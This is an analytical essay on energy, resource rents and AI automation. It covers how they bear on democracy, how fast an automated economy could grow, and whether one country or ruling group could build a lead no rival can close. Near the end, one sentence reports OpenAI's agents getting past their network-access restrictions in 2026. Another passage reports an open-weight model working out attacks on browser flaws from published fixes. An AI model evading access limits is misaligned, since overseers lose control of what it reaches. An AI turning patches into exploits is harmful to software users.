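Strikes by oil workers also helped bring down the Shah. In late 1978 they cut Iran's oil production to a fraction of its usual level, which reduced the income that paid for his army. A ruler with revenue from a resource may not need taxpayers, but he still depends on the people who produce and transport that resource.

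In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that this dependence helped create mass democracy. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal, which came from a limited number of coalfields and travelled along a few railways and canals. Miners worked underground with little supervision and made many of their own decisions. If they struck alongside railwaymen and dockers, they could bring factories and cities to a halt. According to Mitchell, workers used this power to win the vote, stronger unions and welfare programmes.

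Oil needed fewer workers than coal to supply the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced much of the rail transport that coal had relied on, and a tanker could sail to a different port if dockers closed the first one. Mitchell also argues that American planners used Marshall Plan money to move Western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War, partly to weaken the miners' unions.

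Coal did not produce democracy on its own. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union relied heavily on coal, but they banned independent unions and punished strikers. Oil workers also had some of the same power as coal miners, as the Iranian strikes showed. Mitchell's argument is most convincing as an account of where workers had an opportunity to stop the energy supply. They could use that opportunity only if they were able to organise.

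Workers would have no way to stop a power plant that robots built, fuelled and repaired. If people still made its replacement parts or maintained the transmission lines, they could stop it as effectively as miners once stopped a railway. The size and location of the plants would also affect a ruler's control. A ruler could cut off a rebellious city that relied on one large plant, but solar panels on the city's roofs would let it keep some electricity.

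The historian Karl Wittfogel made a related argument about water in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). In his view, large-scale farming in dry regions required dams and canals that no village could build alone. He argued that building and running them gave the state a large bureaucracy and control over huge numbers of labourers, and that no group outside the state was strong enough to resist it. He applied this theory to societies including ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and Peru. Wittfogel, a former Communist, also saw the Soviet Union as a modern form of the same despotism.

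Later research contradicted much of this history. The archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams found that states in Mesopotamia arose before the largest canal systems, so those systems could not have created them. Karl Butzer concluded that local communities managed most early irrigation in Egypt. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described farmers' associations on Bali that shared out water without a central despot.

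Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender tested a different version of the idea in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017). They used geography and climate to identify places where farming depended on irrigation. Comparing countries by how much they irrigate could confuse cause and effect, because autocrats may choose to build canals. Countries where farming depended on irrigation score about six points lower on a 21-point scale of democracy than countries where farmers could rely on rain. A similar pattern appears between regions of the same country.

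They argue that irrigation let landowning elites monopolise water and fertile land, which made them strong enough to resist democracy later. As evidence, they show that land ownership is more unequal in places that depended on irrigation. This doesn't settle the cause, because climate could influence politics in other ways. But if they are right, the danger comes from a few people owning the supply, whether or not running it takes a large bureaucracy. Whether a group could own a new energy source in this way depends on the technology.

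### When AI does the work

Oil states still need workers, even if the workers are not citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, and most can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. AI could do these workers' jobs, and then a ruler would not even have to persuade foreigners to come.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the resource-curse argument to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they need people's work. Once AGI can do that work more cheaply, in their view, powerful actors will have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, which will bring in less revenue than data centres. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace people higher up. They don't think this outcome is inevitable,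 and they recommend making AI safer without giving a few people control of it, spreading AI tools that ordinary people can own and use, and strengthening democratic institutions.

The argument is stronger for AI than for oil in one way, because oil money can hire guards and clerks, who might still disobey, while AI might replace them. It is weaker in another, because the income from AI goes first to the companies that own it, and a government would have to tax or seize it. According to Andersen and Ross, oil began to obstruct democracy only once governments had taken the rent from foreign companies. If the same holds for AI, the president of a country with rich AI companies would not automatically gain the independence from the public that rent can give a ruler, and the companies might gain it instead.

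*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or a plan. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's interests. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their profits to win laws that favour automation, which leaves voters poorer and less able to object.

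Kulveit and his co-authors think even powerful people could lose control in this way, because anyone who kept humans in charge might fall behind competitors who did not. The dozen officials would face this risk too. They would have no domestic rivals, but they might still give their AI more and more decisions to keep ahead of other countries. If their AI really was operator-aligned, they could take those decisions back, though perhaps only by accepting a slower economy.

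Neither work depends on a new energy source. A new source would free a ruler from the population only if machines used most of the energy. An oil state earns its rent by selling oil to foreigners, but the dozen officials keep their fusion design at home and use the electricity there, so they earn nothing from it until people or machines turn it into goods. If people do that work, cheap electricity makes them more productive, and the officials lose more when workers strike.

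If AI and robots already did all the work, though, the threat of a strike would give the people no bargaining power, and more energy could not reduce it further. More energy would weaken their bargaining power most while machines did only some of the work. Suppose people produce 40 units of output and machines, held back by a shortage of electricity, produce 60. If a new energy source triples what the machines produce, total output rises from 100 to 220, and a general strike would reduce it by 18% instead of 40%.

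This assumes that the machines can run without the people. If human mechanics have to keep them going, a strike could stop all 220 units, and the mechanics would have more power than before the breakthrough, even though people's share of output had fallen.

A new energy source would also make it easier to buy the population's acquiescence, as oil states do with jobs and subsidies. Paying 50 million people $10,000 a year costs $500 billion, which is half of a $1 trillion annual government budget but only 5% of a $10 trillion one. A group that became this rich could keep people comfortable while denying them any say in government. People might also be better off than they would have been without the breakthrough, because with abundant electricity the group would have less reason to cut off homes and hospitals to power data centres.

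### Would Norway's protection survive?

Norway discovered a large oilfield in 1969 and remained a democracy. In 1995 its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP, slightly more than Iran's share in 1983, the latest year for which Ross had Iranian figures. But Norway had had parliamentary government since 1884 and universal suffrage since 1913, so its voters already had a way to control the oil money. Their representatives set up a national investment fund in 1990 and later adopted a rule limiting how much of it governments should spend each year.

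Wealth may also have helped Norway. Ross's model predicts that a country of twenty million people that starts exporting $10 billion worth of oil a year will lose 0.93 points on the ten-point democracy scale within five years if its average income was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Rich countries also tend to have stronger institutions, so these figures don't show which of the two protected Norway. Masi and Ricciuti also find that the effect of oil discoveries on democracy differs between countries, and their work is part of a line of research that attributes such differences to the quality of institutions.

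Countries without such institutions can't easily adopt them after the windfall. In Wiens's (2013) formal model, resource wealth itself helps bad institutions persist. This is a serious problem in the energy scenario, where a small group controls the state before the new source arrives. Institutions like Norway's might prevent such a group from taking over, but a group already in power would control the money and have little reason to create a parliament that could take it away.

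Even a country that was still democratic when the windfall came might be less safe than Norway was. Aytaç et al. (2016) found that the political resource curse affects countries where people depend on patrons for jobs and favours, but not countries with "contract-intensive" economies, where people commonly make a living through contracts with strangers. If this is right, part of Norway's protection came from how Norwegians earned their living, and AI could remove that part even if the constitution stayed the same. People who had no work to sell might come to depend on state payments much as clients depend on a patron.

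People who lost their jobs would not immediately lose their votes. Retired people in democracies often have considerable political influence, although they do no paid work. But they live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and a government that mistreated pensioners would still have to face those workers. If nobody's labour was needed, voters would have to rely on courts, elections and the obedience of the people or machines that carried out the law.

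Norway's investment fund is a limited example of democratic control over income that citizens do not work for. The fund invests in foreign shares, bonds and property, and parliament decides how to spend what the government withdraws. But the withdrawals cover only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Much of the rest comes from taxing Norwegians and their businesses, so the government still has a strong financial reason to keep people working.

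## How much faster could an AI-run economy grow with a new energy source?

A new energy source would put the dozen officials' country ahead of others only if an energy shortage was holding back its economy. AI needs several things today, including energy, and a robot economy would need a different mix.

### Is AI short of power or of chips?

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Both figures include data centres that do ordinary computing. Dwarkesh Podcast's *China is killing the US on energy*, a 2025 interview with the entrepreneur Casey Handmer, starts from a higher forecast, in which AI adds hundreds of gigawatts of demand within a decade. Even 200 gigawatts of constant demand would come to about 1,750 terawatt-hours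 a year.

AI companies care more about getting electricity soon than about its price. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, and draws about 12 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $10,500 a year. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $85,000 a year, so free electricity would cut the total yearly cost by only about 11%. A company that already has its chips loses far more than free electricity would save if it has to wait a year for a grid connection.

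*Power Couple?* and *Artificial Intelligence*, both from 2026, treat electricity as the current limit. Some readers of Binder's essays expect chips to become the tighter limit, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, though he hasn't studied them in detail. The tighter limit may also differ between countries. China has added power stations much faster than the United States but has had more trouble getting advanced chips, so a new energy source would help its AI less.

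In the long run, energy limits how many chips anyone can run. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and perhaps another billionfold with solar power in space.

### Robots that build robots

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen. At first, AI would direct human workers and reorganise their firms, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Much later, machines that build things at a very small scale might replace the robots.

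Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling of the number of robots would take about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. They reach this estimate in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, the physical capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

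The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. If the robot works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker, it does about $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it, and a fast-growing robot population would constantly need new factories. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the paid office work that goes into each robot. They present this as a rough research note, and in one passage give "a few years" instead.

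Growth could then speed up. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. This superexponential growth would, taken literally, produce infinitely many robots within six years, so some physical limit has to stop it. Forethought uses biology as a guide to the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

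Energy would limit the final number of robots. If each robot needed 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion of them.

### Why growth can't outrun energy payback

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as building it required. A solar farm that took 2 units of energy to build and yields 1 unit a year has a payback time of two years.

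The energy payback time of solar farms limits growth. If an economy uses all its energy to build more solar farms, farms producing P units a year can supply the energy for P/T units of new annual capacity each year, where T is the payback time in years. Capacity can therefore grow by at most 1/T a year, even if labour, land and machinery are free. If the economy uses only a tenth of its energy for new farms, the limit is a tenth as high.

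The new farms can help build further farms, so growth compounds continuously. At a rate of 1 a year, output multiplies by 2.7 in a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, so a system with a one-year payback can double no faster than once every 8.3 months.

Today's solar panels take about a year, or less in sunny places, to generate the energy used to make them. If energy were the only limit, using all their output to make more panels would double the power supply about every eight months. No power supply grows that fast. Panels take several times longer to earn back the money spent on them, because labour and equipment cost much more than the energy. The energy needed to make panels would become an important limit on growth only if AI and robots removed most of the other limits.

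### How fast could a whole economy copy itself?

Binder extends the same reasoning from solar farms to a whole economy. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machine parts an aluminium smelter needs. The American government compiles these tables from business surveys, and the latest detailed set is for 2017. Binder adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out, then replaces human workers with robots and computers. Replacing labour costs little, because a $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

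If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, the output of each good has to equal:

materials used up by industry + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

The largest g that satisfies this for every good at once is the economy's maximum growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. The rate measures growth in physical output rather than GDP, because GDP would be hard to interpret once machines had made most goods extremely cheap.

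Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year if robots and plants run almost continuously. Poorer ores and costlier fuel reduce it to 0.70, and construction delays reduce it to 0.59, at which the economy doubles every 14 months. If people consume part of the output, as a standard economic model of saving predicts, the rate falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to just over two years.

These figures assume that the robot economy still has offices, payroll departments and lorry cabs. Removing what only human workers need raises the maximum to 1.15 a year if construction delays are ignored. Binder calculates 0.88 with delays included.

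He also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long the industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including the amount other industries would use in supplying it.

| Industry | Payback with current technology | Payback if electricity and present solar panels replace fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 570 days |
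| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The whole economy grows much more slowly than any figure in the middle column would allow, because each industry has to supply all the others as well as itself. But energy has the longest payback times, and solar power's is by far the longest of all. Solar panels need a lot of manufacturing before they produce anything, whereas a gas-fired power station is cheap to build and burns fuel that has been in the ground for millions of years.

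### What would free energy add?

Removing all energy inputs from the model shows the most that any energy breakthrough could add to growth with otherwise unchanged methods.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from present solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Current technology, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Free energy | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |

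If a group replaced fossil fuels with free energy, its economy would grow only about 30% faster, because growth would then be limited by how quickly it could make machine tools and steel. Machine tools are needed to make the metal parts of other machine tools, and steelworks contain a lot of steel. Binder finds that an economy growing as fast as possible would devote a fifth of its output to construction and about 17% to machinery, compared with 1.1% for machinery in the United States today.

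How quickly the group would pull ahead of a rival depends on the rival's energy source. The ratio of the group's economy to the rival's grows tenfold in a time equal to 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the difference between their growth rates. That takes about 6.6 years (2.3/0.35) against a rival growing at a rate of 1.15 per year, and about 2.3 years (2.3/1.02) against one limited to present solar panels.

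The 6.6-year case would be almost impossible on Earth. By then the leader's output would have grown about 19,000-fold. If the leader started with a quarter of the world's energy use, and that use grew in step with output, it would use nearly 5,000 times as much energy as humanity does now. If fusion supplied that much, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. In the 2.3-year case, the leader's output grows 30-fold and the rival's threefold, which would be possible on Earth.

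The new energy source would therefore give the group a large lead mainly over rivals that had run out of fossil fuels or refused to burn them. According to Binder, building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal and gas would last much longer. Burning them would do terrible damage to the climate, but a government that feared conquest might accept that.

All these rates are upper limits, not forecasts, for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything, already has the right mix of industries and can use new equipment immediately.

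The rate of reinvestment may matter as much as energy. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. Its growth rate is therefore 0.4 lower, and after two years it produces about half as much as the other. That gap is slightly larger than the 0.35 difference between growth with free energy and growth with current technology. A group that did not have to please voters could hold down consumption to reinvest more, even without a new energy source. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

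### Cheap plants or quick ones?

The dozen officials' fusion plants take three months to build, while their rivals need three years for a power plant. Binder uses a toy model that can show what such a difference is worth. It has only one kind of capital, which would grow at a rate a if it could start work immediately. If each new unit takes L years to build, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

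If everything takes three years to build and a is 1.15, the economy grows at 0.37 a year. Free energy raises a to 1.5 but increases growth only to 0.42. Cutting construction time to three months, with energy still at its old price, increases growth to 0.91. In this model, the officials gain far more from building quickly than from free electricity. These figures exaggerate the effect of building power plants faster, because factories would also have to go up in three months and because the model assumes that builders commit all the materials on the first day.

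A fusion plant that was neither cheap nor quick to build would add very little to growth. In Binder's model, nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 allows a growth rate of 0.50, while solar panels with four hours of batteries allow 0.45. If fusion cost about as much as fission, the group's economy would grow only slightly faster than that of a rival using solar panels, although four hours of batteries would not last the rival through the night.

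A new energy source might help more while the economy was still changing over to robots. The United States produces too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow near the maximum rate. Binder calculates that, after full automation, output of machinery and metals could double within months. Energy output would take about four or five years to double, because the energy industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, and about half as long to double again. During those first years, a power plant that needed less equipment would help the slowest-growing part of the economy expand faster. But the group would have to build it with the same scarce machine tools that everything else requires. Saving more than about 70% of output would not help, because the factories that make machines could not expand any faster.

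History offers some evidence that a new energy source can matter more than its share of costs suggests. Between 1750 and the height of the Industrial Revolution, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. Land should have become much more expensive, since it supplied food, firewood and fodder for working animals, yet rents hardly rose. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay that draws on research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, attributes this mostly to coal and steam power, which let Britain grow without using more land for fuel. The timing fits, but flat rents show only that land had become less important, not what replaced it. An input-output table from 1700 could not have predicted this change, because it would have recorded only the methods already in use. The 1.5 ceiling has the same weakness, since nearly free energy might lead people to replace steel and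 machine tools with methods that now use too much energy to be worthwhile.

### A solar grid that could double in two weeks

Binder also asked how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself if engineers designed it only for that purpose. His answer uses solar power and known physics.

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to protect them outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's panel is a plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 million joules to make. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

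The payback time for the complete system is about ten days if the electricity has to travel 1,000 kilometres and some of it has to be stored for the night. The panels account for less than two days, and the iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, account for two more. Cables, converters and aluminium power lines account for nearly seven.

The factories also take energy to build. A factory that runs for 30 years spreads this cost over a huge output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little. If g is the growth rate per day, the average factory has been running for only 1/g days. Binder's estimates for 36 manufacturing processes give:

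g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time in days before counting the factories, and 154g is what the factories add. Solving for g gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time to build the factories and process the materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. With factories as heavy and expensive as today's, the grid would still double in about a month.

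This calculation is for a design that nobody has built. Perovskite cells of this type are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder used AI to help design the system and to estimate the size and construction time of its factories. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings from today's world power supply, unless the builders took iodine from seawater and changed the recipe for the cells. The design assumes plenty of robots, factories close together and no delay for permits.

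The 16-day figure applies only to the energy system. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could well be slower to multiply, though he finds their limits harder to calculate. If they are slower, energy will stop being the bottleneck long before the grid is doubling every two weeks.

Binder ranks solar power above fusion for fast growth, even though he thinks solar, nuclear and fossil energy could all have payback times of days to weeks at the limits of physics. Fossil fuels run out and warm the climate. Fission plants are large and slow to build, and he expects fusion plants, which are still unproven, to be worse in this respect. In the toy model, with the same ten-day payback but a construction time of three months, fusion capacity could not double in less than about five weeks, even if the factories that make the plants took no resources to build.

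This fits poorly with a scenario that starts with a secret fusion plant. If Binder is right, robots and cheap manufacturing can make solar power, which is already available to everyone, grow faster than fusion. The energy breakthrough would then be a factory that makes very thin solar panels, and the group's advantage would come from its robots and AI.

### Why growth might stay slow

Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He accepts that growth may be slow if machines never learn to do all the work, but he regards that as a prediction about technology, not economics. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a poor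 guide to an economy run by AGI, though Binder's calculations don't show that such an economy will exist. Vasco Grilo, in his introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), likewise thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

Standard growth theory gives some support to the view that growth would be faster. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, explains that twice as many workers with twice as many machines should produce twice as much. They also produce more new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. This process is limited today because a richer economy doesn't produce more people, but if AI can do the work, it can produce more workers, and growth accelerates. Epoch AI's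 *Explosive Growth from AI* calls this strong evidence but warns that other bottlenecks may also be holding growth down.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections of this kind in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI. They judged growth about ten times faster than today's to be plausible but thought nobody should be very confident in it.

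Regulation could slow the spread of robots, and firms take years to adopt new technology. Binder replies that some country will always be tempted to allow the robots, and that a few years' delay does not change where growth ends up. The reply about delay is weaker in the energy scenario, because the group's lead over its rivals may last only a few years.

Demand limits production for consumers, who would not want twice as many cars every year. Some object that an economy therefore cannot double annually, but a ruling group can order more factories, data centres and weapons whether or not anyone wants to buy them.

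Tasks that machines can't do are a more serious problem. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have shown that growth can stay limited even when machines do almost everything, because the few remaining tasks hold back the rest. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. But at his maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year, production would grow 20-fold in only 2.6 years, which leaves little time to automate the hardest jobs. Switching jobs also takes training, and most people can't quickly learn to repair the machines in a chip factory.

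If this limit lasted, it could also erase the lead from a new energy source. A group growing at 1.5 a year would reach the 20-fold limit after two years and then stop. By then it would have gained nearly eightfold on a rival growing at 0.48 a year, but the rival would reach the same limit about four years later.

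## Could a growth lead become one that no rival can close?

In Binder's calculations, two economies of different sizes grow at the same rate if they use the same methods and reinvest the same share of output, so a new energy source gives its owner a growing lead only if it raises that rate. But in an August 2025 Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argued that after AGI, the larger of two otherwise identical economies could grow faster simply because it is larger, until it produced more than 99% of world output. Its government would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

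### Why a larger economy might grow faster

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both double every 30 years, as countries roughly have in recent history, the American economy will still be about eight times as large a century from now.

With superexponential growth, the larger economy pulls ahead, because the growth rate itself rises with size. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

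Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output and its rival with 40, and k is 1/600. At first the leader grows 10% a year and the rival 6.7%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
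|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In year 10 the leader's output would be infinite, so physical limits have to stop the process before then.

The rival reaches 60 units in year 5, five years after the leader did, and stays exactly five years behind. But the same lag produces a much larger gap in size when growth is faster. When economies double every ten years, a country five years ahead is 1.4 times as large as the one behind it. When they double every year, it is 32 times as large. Davidson makes the same point starting from present growth rates. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

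The argument therefore holds only if growth becomes very fast, which most economists don't expect. In one set of simulations for 2025 to 2045, RAND, an American research organisation, found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that would otherwise grow at 3% a year would then double about every ten years. At that rate, a 14-year lead would make the leader only 2.6 times as large as its rival.

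Even having twice a rival's GDP might be dangerous. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why it could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. At the historical rate of growth, GDP does take about 30 years to double. But a country can have a large GDP because it has many people, without having better weapons, and a smaller rival with nuclear weapons might still deter it.

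A new energy source would raise the leader's k. If the leader's k is r times everyone else's, the leader pulls away whenever its starting share of world output is more than 1/(1 + r). With equal technology, r is 1 and the leader needs more than half. Binder's maximum growth rates give only a rough idea of energy's effect on r, because they describe steady growth. By those rates, a leader with free energy would grow about 30% faster than rivals that burn fossil fuels, which lowers the threshold to about 43%. It would grow roughly three times as fast as rivals limited to present solar panels, which lowers the threshold to about 24%. In that case, a country that produced a quarter of world output could just barely outgrow all the others together.

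### Who has more than half of world output?

Countries trade with each other, so a leader may be competing against all the others as a single bloc. Davidson accepts that a country with the same technology as everyone else can't outgrow them unless it, or a bloc it belongs to, starts with more than half of world output.

He thinks AI might bring one country to that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces about one unit of output for every three elsewhere. If AI multiplied that ratio by eight, it would be eight to three, and the American share would be a little over 70%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is weak, though, because Britain's rise took four centuries and its share started so small that an eightfold increase still left 92% of output to other countries.

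A bloc could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada alone left.

A leader with more than half of world output could also insist on terms that preserved its lead, because it would eventually outgrow the others even if all trade stopped. If a country with a quarter of world output stopped trading, its share would shrink towards zero, and its partners would know that. However, the excluded countries would have to stay united, and each might do better by making its own deal with the leader, even if all of them would do worse once everyone had done so.

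No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make those chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of what it was. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and still outgrow the others later.

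In the example of 60 and 40, output would fall to 20 and 13.3, and the leader's runaway growth would come after 30 years instead of 10. If the break came in year 9, when growth was already very fast, it would delay the leader by only two years. Davidson therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss, use the threat of a break to get a better deal, or reduce its trade gradually.

This assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third and the rival's only to half, both would have 20 units and neither would pull ahead. Suppliers such as ASML could also demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months for a second customer with nearly equal AI. Kokotajlo thinks the leader's AI could avoid this by buying the supplier or outbidding it for its parts. Davidson expects that this would still delay the leader by many months.

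### Would rivals catch up by copying?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the strongest objection to the idea that a growth lead could become impossible to close. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it, take it apart and copy it. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt methods that already existed.

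Davidson expects much diffusion after AGI because AI needs factories, materials and manual workers, and no single country has most of these. An American AI company could earn large sums by directing German workers in German factories to build robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax the output. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. He leaves open whether American companies could instead buy the factories, or tell their AI not to help foreign firms copy its designs.

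These sales would benefit both companies, but the rest of Germany would also learn from them how the technology works. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow those of other countries would have to ban many such sales, even though the ban would make the country poorer. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as it is now, because it has competing companies and voters who value free trade and democracy, but the dozen officials would face neither obstacle.

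Copying can also be slow when nobody is trying to prevent it. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's GDP per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The gap grew even though Mali did benefit from industrial technology. Mali had little industry to start from, so its history is a better guide to what might happen in poor countries than in China or Germany.

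Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how much effort it would take to stop diffusion, and argues that automation would slow diffusion down. Today engineers buy a foreign product, take it apart, and sell their own version months or years later. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than people do, the leader would have replaced the product long before human engineers finished copying it. Secrets would also leak less often. Once AI did all the research, no employee would know the important ones, so none could take them to a rival company. Spies could not get jobs in laboratories that had no staff, and hackers would have to defeat AI better than their own.

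Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with clues that the inventor didn't have. AI has already used such clues on a small scale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack the flaws that the fixes repaired, for roughly $1,000 per flaw. Davidson also thought that spies and hackers matter less to the spread of technology than ordinary sales and publications.

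Kokotajlo answered that he meant a leader whose AI was well ahead of everyone else's. If progress is 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson accepted that Germany, using AI six months behind the leader's, might then copy too slowly to catch up.

Davidson expects the burst of progress in AI software to run out, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, those countries could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo disagrees, and thinks the leader might by then own more than half of the world's useful machinery. That would require robots to multiply very quickly. If the first doubling takes a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, a six-month lead increases the number of robots only 1.4-fold.

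Kokotajlo also assumes that it would be easy to stop AI systems from leaking secrets. This is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents more than once got past the restrictions on their network access in 2026.

### How quickly does AI spread now?

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They give a rough measure of how quickly new abilities spread, because any country with enough chips can run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its general index of AI capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found a lag of about three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening.

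The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It was also about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. This test may be more relevant to robot factories than a general index, but it used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

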